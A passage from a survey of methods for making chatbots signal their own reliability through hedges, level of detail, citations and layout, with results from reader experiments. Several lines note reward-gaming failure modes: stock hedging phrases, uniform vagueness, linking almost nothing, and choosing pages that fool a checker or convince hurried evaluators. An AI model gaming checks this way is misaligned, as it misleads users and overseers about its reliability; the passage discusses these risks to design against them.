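Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improved results over standard reinforcement learning by 63% in the best case. Although the models trained on a single dataset, the gains in faithfulness carried over to ten tasks in at least six subject areas without loss of accuracy.

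A separate step turns the scores into words. It looks up hedges for each score, and another language model works them into the text to suit the task and the user's preferred style. Liu and colleagues keep this step apart from the training because reinforcement learning tends to settle on one successful phrase, and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. A model could do well on these measures by starting every doubtful sentence with "It is possible that". The separation also lets a developer change the style without repeating the expensive training.

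Human raters preferred the resulting text to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average. They judged how varied, natural, helpful and suitable the hedges were, but the study did not test whether the hedges helped them spot errors.

### Rewriting finished answers

Many developers who build on a commercial chatbot can't retrain it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a method that changes only the finished text and accounts for readers' disagreement about what a hedge means. It represents a word like "likely" by a Beta distribution, a curve showing how often readers would perceive each probability, rather than by a single value such as 0.7. The curve has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means readers agree more. For example, Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard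 deviations are 0.14 and 0.05.

The method has three steps. It first estimates the perceived confidence of the original answer as a curve of this kind. It then corrects the mean $\mu$ with a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

$$\mu'=\sigma\left(w\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. For example, with $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, an answer that sounds 95% certain gets a target of 73%. The method then searches a list of hedges for those whose curves are closest to the target, and a language model rewrites the answer using those hedges.

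Across five open models and three sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58% and "faithfulness" by up to 66%, though the faithfulness measure compares readers' beliefs with the correct answer rather than with the model's intrinsic confidence. Both maximums come from the kind of question used to fit the correction. The curves were based on language models acting as readers, so the list of hedges may not capture how much people disagree.

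With a positive $w$, the correction formula can raise or lower confidence scores but can't change their ranking. If a chatbot sounds equally certain about everything, all its answers get the same new target and the same level of hedging, which may improve the ECE but leaves the AUC at 0.5. To separate right answers from wrong ones, the method needs a better starting signal, such as token probabilities or agreement among samples. Token probabilities require access to the model's internals, and measuring agreement requires many extra runs.

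### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring stated probabilities | Questions with checkable answers | The model gives up on hard questions or keeps to a few stock values |
| Rewarding the effect on a simulated reader | Checkable answers and a simulated reader that responds as people do | The wording suits the simulated reader better than it suits people |
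| Rewarding agreement with intrinsic confidence | Many samples per question, and a second step to choose the words | The model faithfully reports certainty in false claims |
| Rewriting finished answers | A set of marked answers, a list of hedges and a model to do the rewriting | Every answer gets the same hedge if the original signal is flat |

A model that gives every answer the same hedge can have an ECE of zero if the hedge matches its overall accuracy. Developers therefore need to track the AUC or the share of right answers that are hedged alongside the ECE, since either can reveal this failure. LACIE's ranking also encourages caution, because it treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one.

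Stated confidence can also vary when the answer stays the same. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated responses from an RLCR-trained Llama model and found that those with the same answer often had different confidence scores. Someone who asked twice about Lake Baikal might get the same depth with 90% confidence one time and 60% the next. Damani and colleagues had reported that confidence was mostly consistent, but they kept the answer fixed and repeated only the analysis that follows it. Yu and colleagues had the model generate the whole response again, which is what happens when a user asks twice.

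All the methods with published results on new subjects lose some calibration there:

| Method | Familiar questions (ECE) | New subjects (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, Wang and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| RLCR with training by example first, Wang and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Simulated reader, Band and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The last row compares trivia with expert biomedical questions, and both figures come from simulated readers. On the biomedical questions, a model trained only to be correct had an ECE of 0.62, so Band and colleagues' method still removed nearly half of the calibration error.

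Some of these losses are easier to correct than others. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the AUC barely changed between familiar and new questions (0.69 and 0.68), so the model still ranked its answers about as well, but its confidence was at the wrong level. A correction fitted to a small set of marked answers in the new subject could repair much of that. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the AUC of RLCR fell from 0.82 to 0.69, which means the model ranked its answers less well, and no simple correction can restore the ranking.

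### Do users reject hedged answers?

Developers have some reason to worry that people will dislike a chatbot that admits doubt. Raters slightly favour unhedged statements, and in Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. But that experiment added hedges to right and wrong answers at random, so the hedges did not help people tell which answers to doubt.

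LACIE's test with people is the closest evidence on hedges that carry information. It found no significant increase in rejections of correct answers, although we would expect one if people simply disliked hedged answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also cite *Relying on the Unreliable*, which found that overconfidence did lasting damage to people's trust in a system. A developer who removes hedges to please users may therefore lose them later, at least if they discover the errors.

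The ratings of RLMF suggest that part of the dislike is about style. Raters strongly preferred varied hedges that suited the context over those of the alternative method. But that comparison did not include answers without hedges, and neither study measured whether people would keep using the chatbot. The results therefore weaken the commercial objection but do not refute it.

Band and colleagues point out that refusing to answer, unlike hedging, gives the user no candidate answers to work with. A doctor who reads that condition A is 60% likely and condition B is also possible can order a test to tell them apart.

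### When the model is confidently wrong

A reward for faithfulness alone does nothing about an error that the model repeats in every sample. If a chatbot always wrongly gives Lake Baikal's depth as 1,417 metres, it earns a higher reward for stating that figure without a hedge.

Rewards that use the correct answer, such as the Brier penalty, help only if the model can distinguish its false beliefs from its true ones. If it is equally confident in 100 answers and 90 are right, the best it can do is state 90% for all of them. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but the ten wrong answers are still labelled 90% likely to be right.

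Hedges can even reinforce an error when the model is wrong about which answers are possible. In one of Band and colleagues' examples, their trained model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who trusted this candid-sounding sentence would rule out the correct answer.

Yu and colleagues argue that ordinary training can make this problem worse. A reward for correctness gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree with each other. The model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which then looks as certain as a right one. Their method adds a reward for right answers that agree with the other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. Wrong answers should then vary more, so agreement among samples becomes a better sign of accuracy. The method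 still needs the reward for correctness because, when most answers are wrong, the model could earn the added reward by giving many different wrong answers.

A Llama model trained this way on HotpotQA was tested there and on three other sets of questions. On average, the training lowered the ECE of the confidence inferred from agreement among samples from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. On the three other sets, accuracy hardly changed, so the model still made about as many errors, but they were easier to detect. This confidence can be inferred only by comparing samples, so a reader who sees a single answer doesn't benefit until another step puts the confidence into words.

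## Making detail, citations and layout depend on what the model can support

Besides hedging a doubtful claim, a chatbot can give only as much detail as it is likely to get right. Suppose someone asks when a company was founded. The chatbot's best guess, "1874", has a 35% chance of being right, while "the 1870s" has a 70% chance and "the late nineteenth century" has a 95% chance. A chatbot that must be at least 90% sure would give the last answer.

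Each vaguer answer is more likely to be right but gives less information. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measure the information in a date by how far it narrows down a 1,000-year window:

$$G=\frac{\ln(1000/\Omega)}{\ln(1000/\Omega^{*})}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the length in years of the period that the answer names, and $\Omega^{*}$ is one day, the most exact answer possible. A right answer scores $G$, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. Applied to the example, this gives:

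| Answer | Length of period | Score if right | Chance of being right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 1 year | 0.54 | 35% | −0.46 |
| The 1870s | 10 years | 0.36 | 70% | −0.05 |
| The late nineteenth century | About 30 years | 0.27 | 95% | 0.21 |

The vaguest answer scores highest because errors are penalized so heavily. With no penalty for errors, the second and third answers would score almost the same (0.25 and 0.26), so the best level of detail depends on how much harm an error does.

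### Finding the level of detail a model can support

The simplest way to estimate such chances is to ask the same question several times and see what the answers share. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) describe asking ChatGPT when the professor Mark Bils was born. It gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. Their method has a model combine the sampled answers into the most specific answer consistent with all of them, in this case "1958".

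Yona and colleagues report a gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy, but this figure compares two ways of marking the same answers, one that accepts only the most specific answer and one that also accepts vaguer correct ones. The fall in wrong answers is a better measure of the method's effect. For one of the two PaLM 2 models they tested, the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" reduced wrong answers by about as much, but the model then declined up to 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under the new method. Some of the vaguer answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person.

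Sampling many answers for every user takes a lot of compute, so Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the level of detail in a single answer. They asked each model 20 times about the birth and death of famous people and found the most exact value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. They then trained each model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common.

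A model could also raise its score by being vague about everything. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared the trained models with a fixed rule that cut every date to the same level, usually the year. They chose the level that scored best on the test questions, which favoured the rule. The table shows average scores on dates, multiplied by 100:

| Model (parameters) | Before training | Fixed rule | After training |
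|---|---|---|---|
| LFM (1.2 billion) | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral (3 billion) | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen (9 billion) | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma (31 billion) | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Ministral and Qwen clearly beat the fixed rule, so they must have learned more than just to be vague. Gemma, the largest model, would have done better by giving the year every time. On new kinds of question, training led Gemma to replace many refusals with wrong answers. The researchers suspect that requiring only 80% agreement encouraged it to answer when it should have declined.

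On three further sets of questions, all four models were more likely to give a vaguer answer when their original answer had been less certain. The strength of this link varied widely, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 11.26. Where the link is strong, an exact figure can become a valid cue to reliability, because the model tends to give one only when it is more certain.

### A guarantee on the error rate

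In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) add a statistical guarantee. They sample 100 answers per question from a small Llama model and group them by meaning. They start with the most common answer and gradually add the groups closest to it, and GPT-4o writes a claim covering the set at each step. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020 and other samples give 2019 or 2016, the first vaguer claim covers 2019 and 2020. A setting $\lambda$ determines how many of the 100 answers the claim must cover.

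The developer tries different settings on calibration questions with known answers and keeps those that satisfy

$$P\bigl(R(\lambda)\le\epsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $R(\lambda)$ is the error rate on new questions, $\epsilon$ is the highest rate the developer will accept, and $\alpha$ is the risk that the calibration questions are misleading. Suppose the developer accepts 10% errors and sets $\alpha$ at 5%. A setting that makes 35 errors on 500 questions passes, because a true error rate of 10% would produce so few errors less than 2% of the time. A setting with 45 errors fails. Its observed rate is only 9%, but a true rate of 10% would produce 45 errors or fewer about a quarter of the time. (A developer who tries many settings needs a stricter test, since one of them may pass by luck.)

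The guarantee applies only if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and the marking is correct. A developer who calibrates on trivia gets no guarantee for questions about drug doses. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so a chatbot could meet a 10% limit with 2% errors on easy subjects and 40% on a few hard ones.

Jiang and colleagues calibrated on half of SimpleQA and tested on the other half. Accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to the bottom of it, so the answers were not much vaguer than necessary.

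The guarantee doesn't require an answer to be useful. The researchers trained a model on 3,770 of these rewrites and had it rewrite claims to different levels of confidence. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level they show. At a moderate level, it shortened a man's birthdate from May 8, 1994 to just the year. At a higher level, it gave almost no information, writing only that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

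### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and making all of them vaguer because one date is doubtful would lose most of the detail the model can support. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split an answer into claims and prompt the model for its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. It then combines the claims into a single text.

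To measure what this loses, they count how many people or things each claim could describe. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ is the set that fits claim $c$, the information in the claim is

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\ln|E_c|}{\ln|E|}$$

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim carries about 30% less information.

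Making doubtful claims vaguer left fewer errors than deleting them when both methods kept the same amount of information. Averaged over all thresholds and five models, the share of wrong claims was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects.

Readers' preference for the vaguer text seems to depend on how good the model is. In 100 comparisons, language models acting as judges found the vaguer text more useful 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 comparisons and the vaguer text in 3. As with hedges placed at random, caution does more harm when most of the claims are already right.

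Goren and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their threshold, assuming that new claims are exchangeable with the calibration claims, which roughly means that any ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption is doubtful for claims from the same answer, because they tend to be right or wrong together. When the researchers calibrated on LongFact and tested on biographies, the threshold controlled errors less well but still had some effect.

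Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, build claim-by-claim confidence into the model through training. Their model lists its claims with a confidence for each, such as 0.3 for a date it can't confirm. They first teach it this format. Next, they show it pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence scores, and train it to favour the output whose scores better match the facts. Finally, they reward accurate claims:

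$$r=\sum_{k}(z_k-0.6)$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if search results support claim $k$ and 0 if they don't. A claim with probability $p$ of being supported adds $p-0.6$ to the reward on average, so including it raises the average reward only if $p$ is above 0.6. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, so this stage does not directly train the confidence scores.

Training in separate stages gave an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 when the researchers rewarded accuracy and confidence together, using a Brier penalty like the one in RLCR. With the combined reward, about 95% of the confidence scores rose above 0.9. Most claims became correct during training, so the model could easily score well by stating high confidence everywhere.

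For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of accurate claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The confidence scores improved less consistently. Their AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact, but on biographies it fell from 0.69 to 0.68 and the expected calibration error (ECE) worsened from 0.12 to 0.19. After training, the system can omit claims below a chosen confidence and print the score beside each remaining one. It doesn't replace a doubtful claim with a less specific one, such as giving the decade when the year is uncertain.

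### Attaching a link only when the source supports the claim

A chatbot can follow a similar procedure for links. It splits its answer into claims and finds a page for each. A checker, usually another language model, then reads the page and decides whether it supports the claim. If so, the chatbot attaches the link. Otherwise, it can look for another page, make the claim vaguer, leave it without a link or remove it. For example, if the answer gives Lake Baikal's depth as 1,417 metres but the page gives 1,642 metres, the chatbot can change the claim to "more than 1,400 metres", which the page supports.

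Two measures of how well citations work are precision, the share of links that support the claims they are attached to, and recall, the share of claims that their links adequately support. Suppose an answer has ten claims, eight of them have one link each, and six of those links support their claims. Precision is then 75% and recall is 60%. Removing the two bad links raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 60%. If the chatbot linked only its safest claim, precision would also be 100%, but recall would be 10%.

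Neither measure shows whether a claim is true, since a page can support a claim and still be wrong. The risk is greater when a chatbot writes its answer before looking for sources, because it may find the one page that agrees with an error and ignore many that don't. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found that 18% of the methods using outside sources searched after writing, while 58% searched before. Most systems cited whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% pointed to a sentence, which would be much quicker for readers to check.

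Checkers make mistakes too. On 500 hand-marked claims, the program that Goren and colleagues used to check claims against Wikipedia accepted 90.5% of the supported claims and, by their figures, about 9% of the unsupported ones. If 30% of the links in a chatbot's draft fail to support their claims, roughly the rate in the large audit of search-based models, a checker with these error rates would reduce that to about 4% of the remaining links, but it would also remove nearly a tenth of the good ones.

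*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that could keep a claim, make it vaguer or remove it, depending on the evidence. GPT-5.4's original answers contained 11,705 claims, about 900 of them unsupported. Editing reduced that to about 150. The reported scores imply that the checker made about 260 claims vaguer and removed 620. A version that could only remove claims deleted 882, so allowing vaguer claims preserved some of the content of about 30% of those. The gain was modest, probably because most of the original claims already had support.

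Many developers would rather train a chatbot to produce supported text than correct every answer. In Schreieder and colleagues' review, which covers work up to February 2025, 45% of the studies trained the model, mostly on examples of good output and less often with reinforcement learning.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models using evidence from a search engine. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. They trained the model to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. They measured the results with a score that combines the share of claims with support and the number of supported claims. Scores improved even when the model had retrieved documents to work from, and in that setting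 the average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of questions rose from 75.2 to 84.8.

Both this training and Liu and Wang's reward claims that have support somewhere on the web, but neither teaches the model to cite the page that supports each claim. Rewarding supported links would require checking whether the cited page supports the claim. The reward would also need to include recall, since a model can maximise precision by linking almost nothing. Even then, the model might learn to make only claims that are easy to source, or to choose pages that fool the checker, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments learned to convince hurried evaluators.

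### What people want cited

Training can also teach a model which claims people want a source for. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences most often. They chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time, and every model tested chose those sentences less often than people did.

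Before training, models agreed with people on 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree, and the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. Training on half of the pairs raised agreement by an average of 5.76% across five models, or about 3 percentage points. Three models improved by 9% to 12%, while the other two got slightly worse. The smallest model improved most, having done no better than guessing before training.

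Neither the models nor the participants looked at a source, so a model could agree perfectly with people about which sentences need a link and still attach a useless page to each. Training on these preferences alone might put more links on exact figures, whether or not the links support them. The preferences are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. A developer who can check only some claims could reasonably start with medical statements and figures.

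### Answer length and layout

Removing doubtful claims makes answers shorter. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, final answers from three Qwen models shrank by 56% to 63%, while their reasoning shrank by at most 13%. To test whether the reliability labels caused this, the researchers changed some of them. Relabelling unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that training for accuracy reduced the number of claims in long answers.

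This makes length depend on what the model can support, but length may still be a poor cue to reliability. Suppose a chatbot removes every claim below 90% confidence and has 20 claims left about Lake Baikal but only 5 about a small local lake. If the filter works equally well on both subjects, the remaining claims in the two answers are equally reliable. The longer answer shows that the model can support more claims about its subject, but not which claims to doubt. It is also more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, the short answer is error-free 77% of the time and the long one 36%. Readers also can't see what the chatbot removed, and an answer may be short just because the question was simple.

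None of these methods ties headings, bold type or lists to reliability, but a developer could try it. A chatbot might use bold only for claims that have passed a source check, or put confirmed and unconfirmed claims under separate headings. As with links, training would have to reward emphasis more on right claims than on wrong ones. But a model could get that reward by emphasising safe, obvious facts, such as that Lake Baikal is in Russia, and bold would then mark claims that are right without helping readers.

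Layout also has to make answers easy to use. Headings help readers find the part they need, and bold type draws attention to what matters most. A warning that two medicines may interact should stand out even if the model is only 60% sure of it. If bold meant both "important" and "confirmed", the chatbot would have to either play down the warning or make it look confirmed, and readers couldn't tell which meaning applied. A separate label, such as "source checked", would show which claims are confirmed and leave bold type for emphasis.

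### When cues contradict each other

A chatbot that sets its wording, level of detail and citations separately can send mixed signals. For example, it might write that Lake Baikal is "possibly 1,417 metres deep" and add three links. The word "possibly" suggests that the answer is uncertain, but the exact figure and the links suggest that the chatbot looked up the depth.

A citation could cancel out much of a hedge's effect on readers' trust. In the invented audit, a hedge lowered readers' estimates by 15 points and a citation raised them by 12. If these effects add up, readers would trust a hedged answer with a citation only 3 points less than a plain one, even though hedged answers were right 37.5 points less often. The experiments on readers described so far did not test this combination, so we don't know how people resolve the conflict.

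Sometimes there is no real contradiction. The three links may support other facts about the lake, or they may give three different depths, which would be a good reason to hedge. The chatbot should place each link beside the claim it supports and, if the sources disagree, say so.

A hedge can also leave unclear which part of an exact claim is doubtful. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" might express doubt about the day, the month or the year. A vaguer date removes that ambiguity, but it may hide from readers that the model had a more exact guess. They suggest combining the two approaches. For the company in the first example, the chatbot could write "founded in the late nineteenth century, probably in the 1870s". The century is 95% likely to be right and needs no hedge, so "probably" applies only to the decade, which is 70% likely to be right. The chatbot leaves out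 the exact year, which is only 35% likely to be right.

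## Testing the trained model on readers

Automatic measures can show that a retrained chatbot's hedges, details and links follow its reliability more closely than before. Only an experiment with people can show whether readers respond by rejecting more of the wrong answers.

Making a model much better calibrated may have little effect on how people use its answers. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network that forecasts rain. A standard correction cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008. They showed each version of the forecasts to 30 people, who each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely, and their stated trust did not appear to differ. An experiment on loan approvals gave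 the same result.

Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the researchers also allowed for how people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a model of decision-making from behavioural economics, gives the perceived probability as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, a value fitted to people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore displayed numbers more extreme than the calibrated ones. A developer who looked only at the ECE would have rejected this version, because the displayed numbers no longer matched the share of rainy days. However, people can decide well without following a forecast closely. For example, a couple may sensibly move their wedding indoors at a 30% chance of rain.

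Nizri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing people a model's confidence made their trust better match its performance but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with the model. Improvement also depended on whether the person knew things the model didn't.

### How to set up the test

A good test compares the original chatbot with the retrained one on questions that were in neither one's training data. Researchers assign each reader to one of the two chatbots at random. The share of right answers that readers see should match the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a reader who sees 20 answers should see about 18 right ones.

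A third group of readers is worth including. They see the retrained chatbot's answers with the hedges shuffled at random among the answers. If they reject as many wrong answers as the readers who see the hedges where the chatbot put them, the training has only made people warier in general.

Readers should be free to open the links or search the web, as they would be at home, while the researchers record what they open and how long they take to check. The main comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether or not they checked anything.

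The researchers then need to measure three things. The first is perceived confidence, the probability readers assign to each answer being right, which gives an ECE and an AUC to compare with the model's own. The second is how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, reported separately. The third is decision quality, which puts a value on readers' decisions to accept or reject answers. Asking for a probability may itself make readers suspicious, so it is safer to ask after they have decided, or to ask only half of them.

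Detecting a small drop in acceptance of right answers takes far more data than detecting a large drop in acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose retraining lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 45% and of right answers from 80% to 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting each change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 60 judgements of wrong answers per group but nearly 1,700 of right answers. If each reader judges 18 right answers, that requires at least 93 readers per group, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A small test, such as LACIE's, can therefore detect that readers accept fewer wrong answers but miss that they also accept fewer right ones.

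### Whether the trade is worth making

The same invented figures show why the loss matters. Suppose readers see 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones. They gain 1 point for accepting a right answer, lose 3 for accepting a wrong one, and score nothing for an answer they reject:

| | Original chatbot | Retrained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 144 (80%) | 136.8 (76%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
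| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 102 | 109.8 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 130 | 127.8 |

After retraining, readers accept 5 fewer wrong answers but also 7.2 fewer right ones. Retraining therefore helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.44 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. When errors do little harm, retraining makes the overall result slightly worse.

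The chatbot's accuracy matters as much as the stakes. If it is right with probability $a$ and a wrong answer costs $c$, retraining changes the average score per answer by

$$0.25\,c\,(1-a)-0.04\,a$$

This is positive when $a$ is below about 95% if $c$ is 3, and below about 86% if $c$ is 1. Even when $c$ is 3, the same hedging that helped at 90% accuracy would lower readers' scores if the chatbot were right 98% of the time. These thresholds assume that the chatbot's accuracy doesn't affect how often readers accept its right answers or its wrong ones. That is doubtful, since people who rarely meet an error may become less careful.

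Checking also takes time. If the retrained chatbot's hedges led readers to make 20 more checks, and each took time worth half a point, the checks would take 10 points' worth of time, more than the 7.8 points gained. But this scoring leaves out the benefit of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

### Highlighting or hiding doubtful text

No published experiment follows this whole design. Several approximate parts of it by telling readers which claims in a text are doubtful, but none of these trains a model to do so.

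Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 IBM employees four short biographies each, written by ChatGPT about little-known people. On average, 43% of the claims in a biography were wrong. The researchers used labels from human annotators to highlight the wrong claims, highlight the right ones, delete the wrong ones or make them vaguer. A biography might say that someone moved "to another country in the 1950s" instead of to Paris in 1950. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a link to the Wikipedia article first:

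| What readers saw | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Right claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong claims deleted | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong claims made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Readers of text with claims deleted or made vaguer judged significantly more statements correctly than readers who saw the wrong claims highlighted, but not significantly more than readers of the original text. They also trusted the AI more than all the other groups did. Readers who saw the highlighting did worst, scoring 12 points below readers of the original text, perhaps because fewer of them opened the link. But each group had only about 30 people, and neither the 12-point gap nor the difference in link use was significant.

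These results make deletion and vagueness look better than they would be in practice, for two reasons. First, the researchers used the annotators' labels as a perfect detector and corrected the vaguer text by hand. A chatbot that relied on its own confidence would delete some right claims and leave some wrong ones, which readers might then assume had been checked. Second, once the false claims were gone, readers no longer had an AI's word for them when asked about them. The experiment therefore shows that people do better with a more accurate text, but not that they become better at judging a text with errors in it.

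Colouring every phrase of an answer, from red for doubtful to green for well supported, raised readers' trust in two experiments reported in *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025). Each experiment had 104 participants, all IBM employees, who saw an answer beside a reliable source text, first plain and then with several kinds of marking. With every phrase coloured, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. About half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong, so it isn't clear that readers should have trusted it more.

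Do and colleagues argue that the colours moved trust in the right direction for each reader. People who had noticed the errors trusted the system more once it flagged them, and people who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted it less. The second group had only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other. People selected for an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. The experiments measured only ratings, so they don't show whether anyone would have made a better decision.

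Li and Aral's green and orange highlighting, by contrast, lowered average trust. This may be because Do and colleagues' participants had the source text and could see the errors for themselves, so accurate colours were evidence that the system worked. Li and Aral's participants had nothing to check the colours against, so an orange sentence would only have given them a reason to doubt the answer. Ordinary chatbot users usually have nothing to check against either. *When Should I Trust This?* also cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers, the same trade-off as in the payoff example.

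Highlights can also mislead if they mark the wrong thing. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that has a model highlight the facts in a question that its answer uses. Because the highlights might persuade people to accept wrong answers, the researchers had a second model rate each highlight. It gave a high rating to 79.2% of the highlights in right answers and 73.0% of those in wrong answers. It gave a low rating to 6.0% of those in right answers and 13.8% of those in wrong answers. If right and wrong answers had equally many highlights, 52% of the highlights with a high rating would come from right answers, compared with 30% of those with a low rating. High ratings would therefore barely help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, though low ratings would help somewhat.

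### Helping readers choose what to check

A long answer may contain more doubtful claims than a reader has time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks those claims, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Eighteen students used both, on different texts. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five claims.

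With the simpler labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on claims that turned out to be right, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the task less demanding.

Participants' verdicts improved less clearly. They judged 72.5% of the checked claims correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be chance with so few participants. Nearly all the claims they checked with U-Lens were wrong, so they often failed to reach the right verdict even after checking an error. The better display mainly helped people find doubtful claims rather than establish whether they were true.

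A ranked list can also draw attention away from everything that isn't on it. Six of the 18 participants said that the tool fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. A test of such a tool should therefore include errors that the tool misses and count how many readers catch them, so that developers don't assume that readers who check faster also miss fewer errors.

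### What readers learn over repeated use

A single session can't show what happens when a chatbot's confidence misleads its users. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, people saw a question, an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then found out if they were right. The questions had invented premises, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

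One group had ordinary rounds throughout. Another had ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The errors lowered the average bet from 7 to 5 cents and the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%. A third group instead saw five right answers with a confidence of 10% to 40%. This lowered their bets less than the confident errors did, but reduced their later earnings almost as much. They won 4.2 cents per round, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with no disruption.

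The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Earned from round 19 on | Correct judgements up to round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 | Average bet after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 188¢ | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 193¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 158¢ | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 147¢ | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 118¢ | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ |

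People who saw nine errors regained much of their judgement in the later rounds as they relearned how to use the confidence scores. But they still didn't trust the scores enough to profit from this, and kept betting about a cent less than people who saw no errors.

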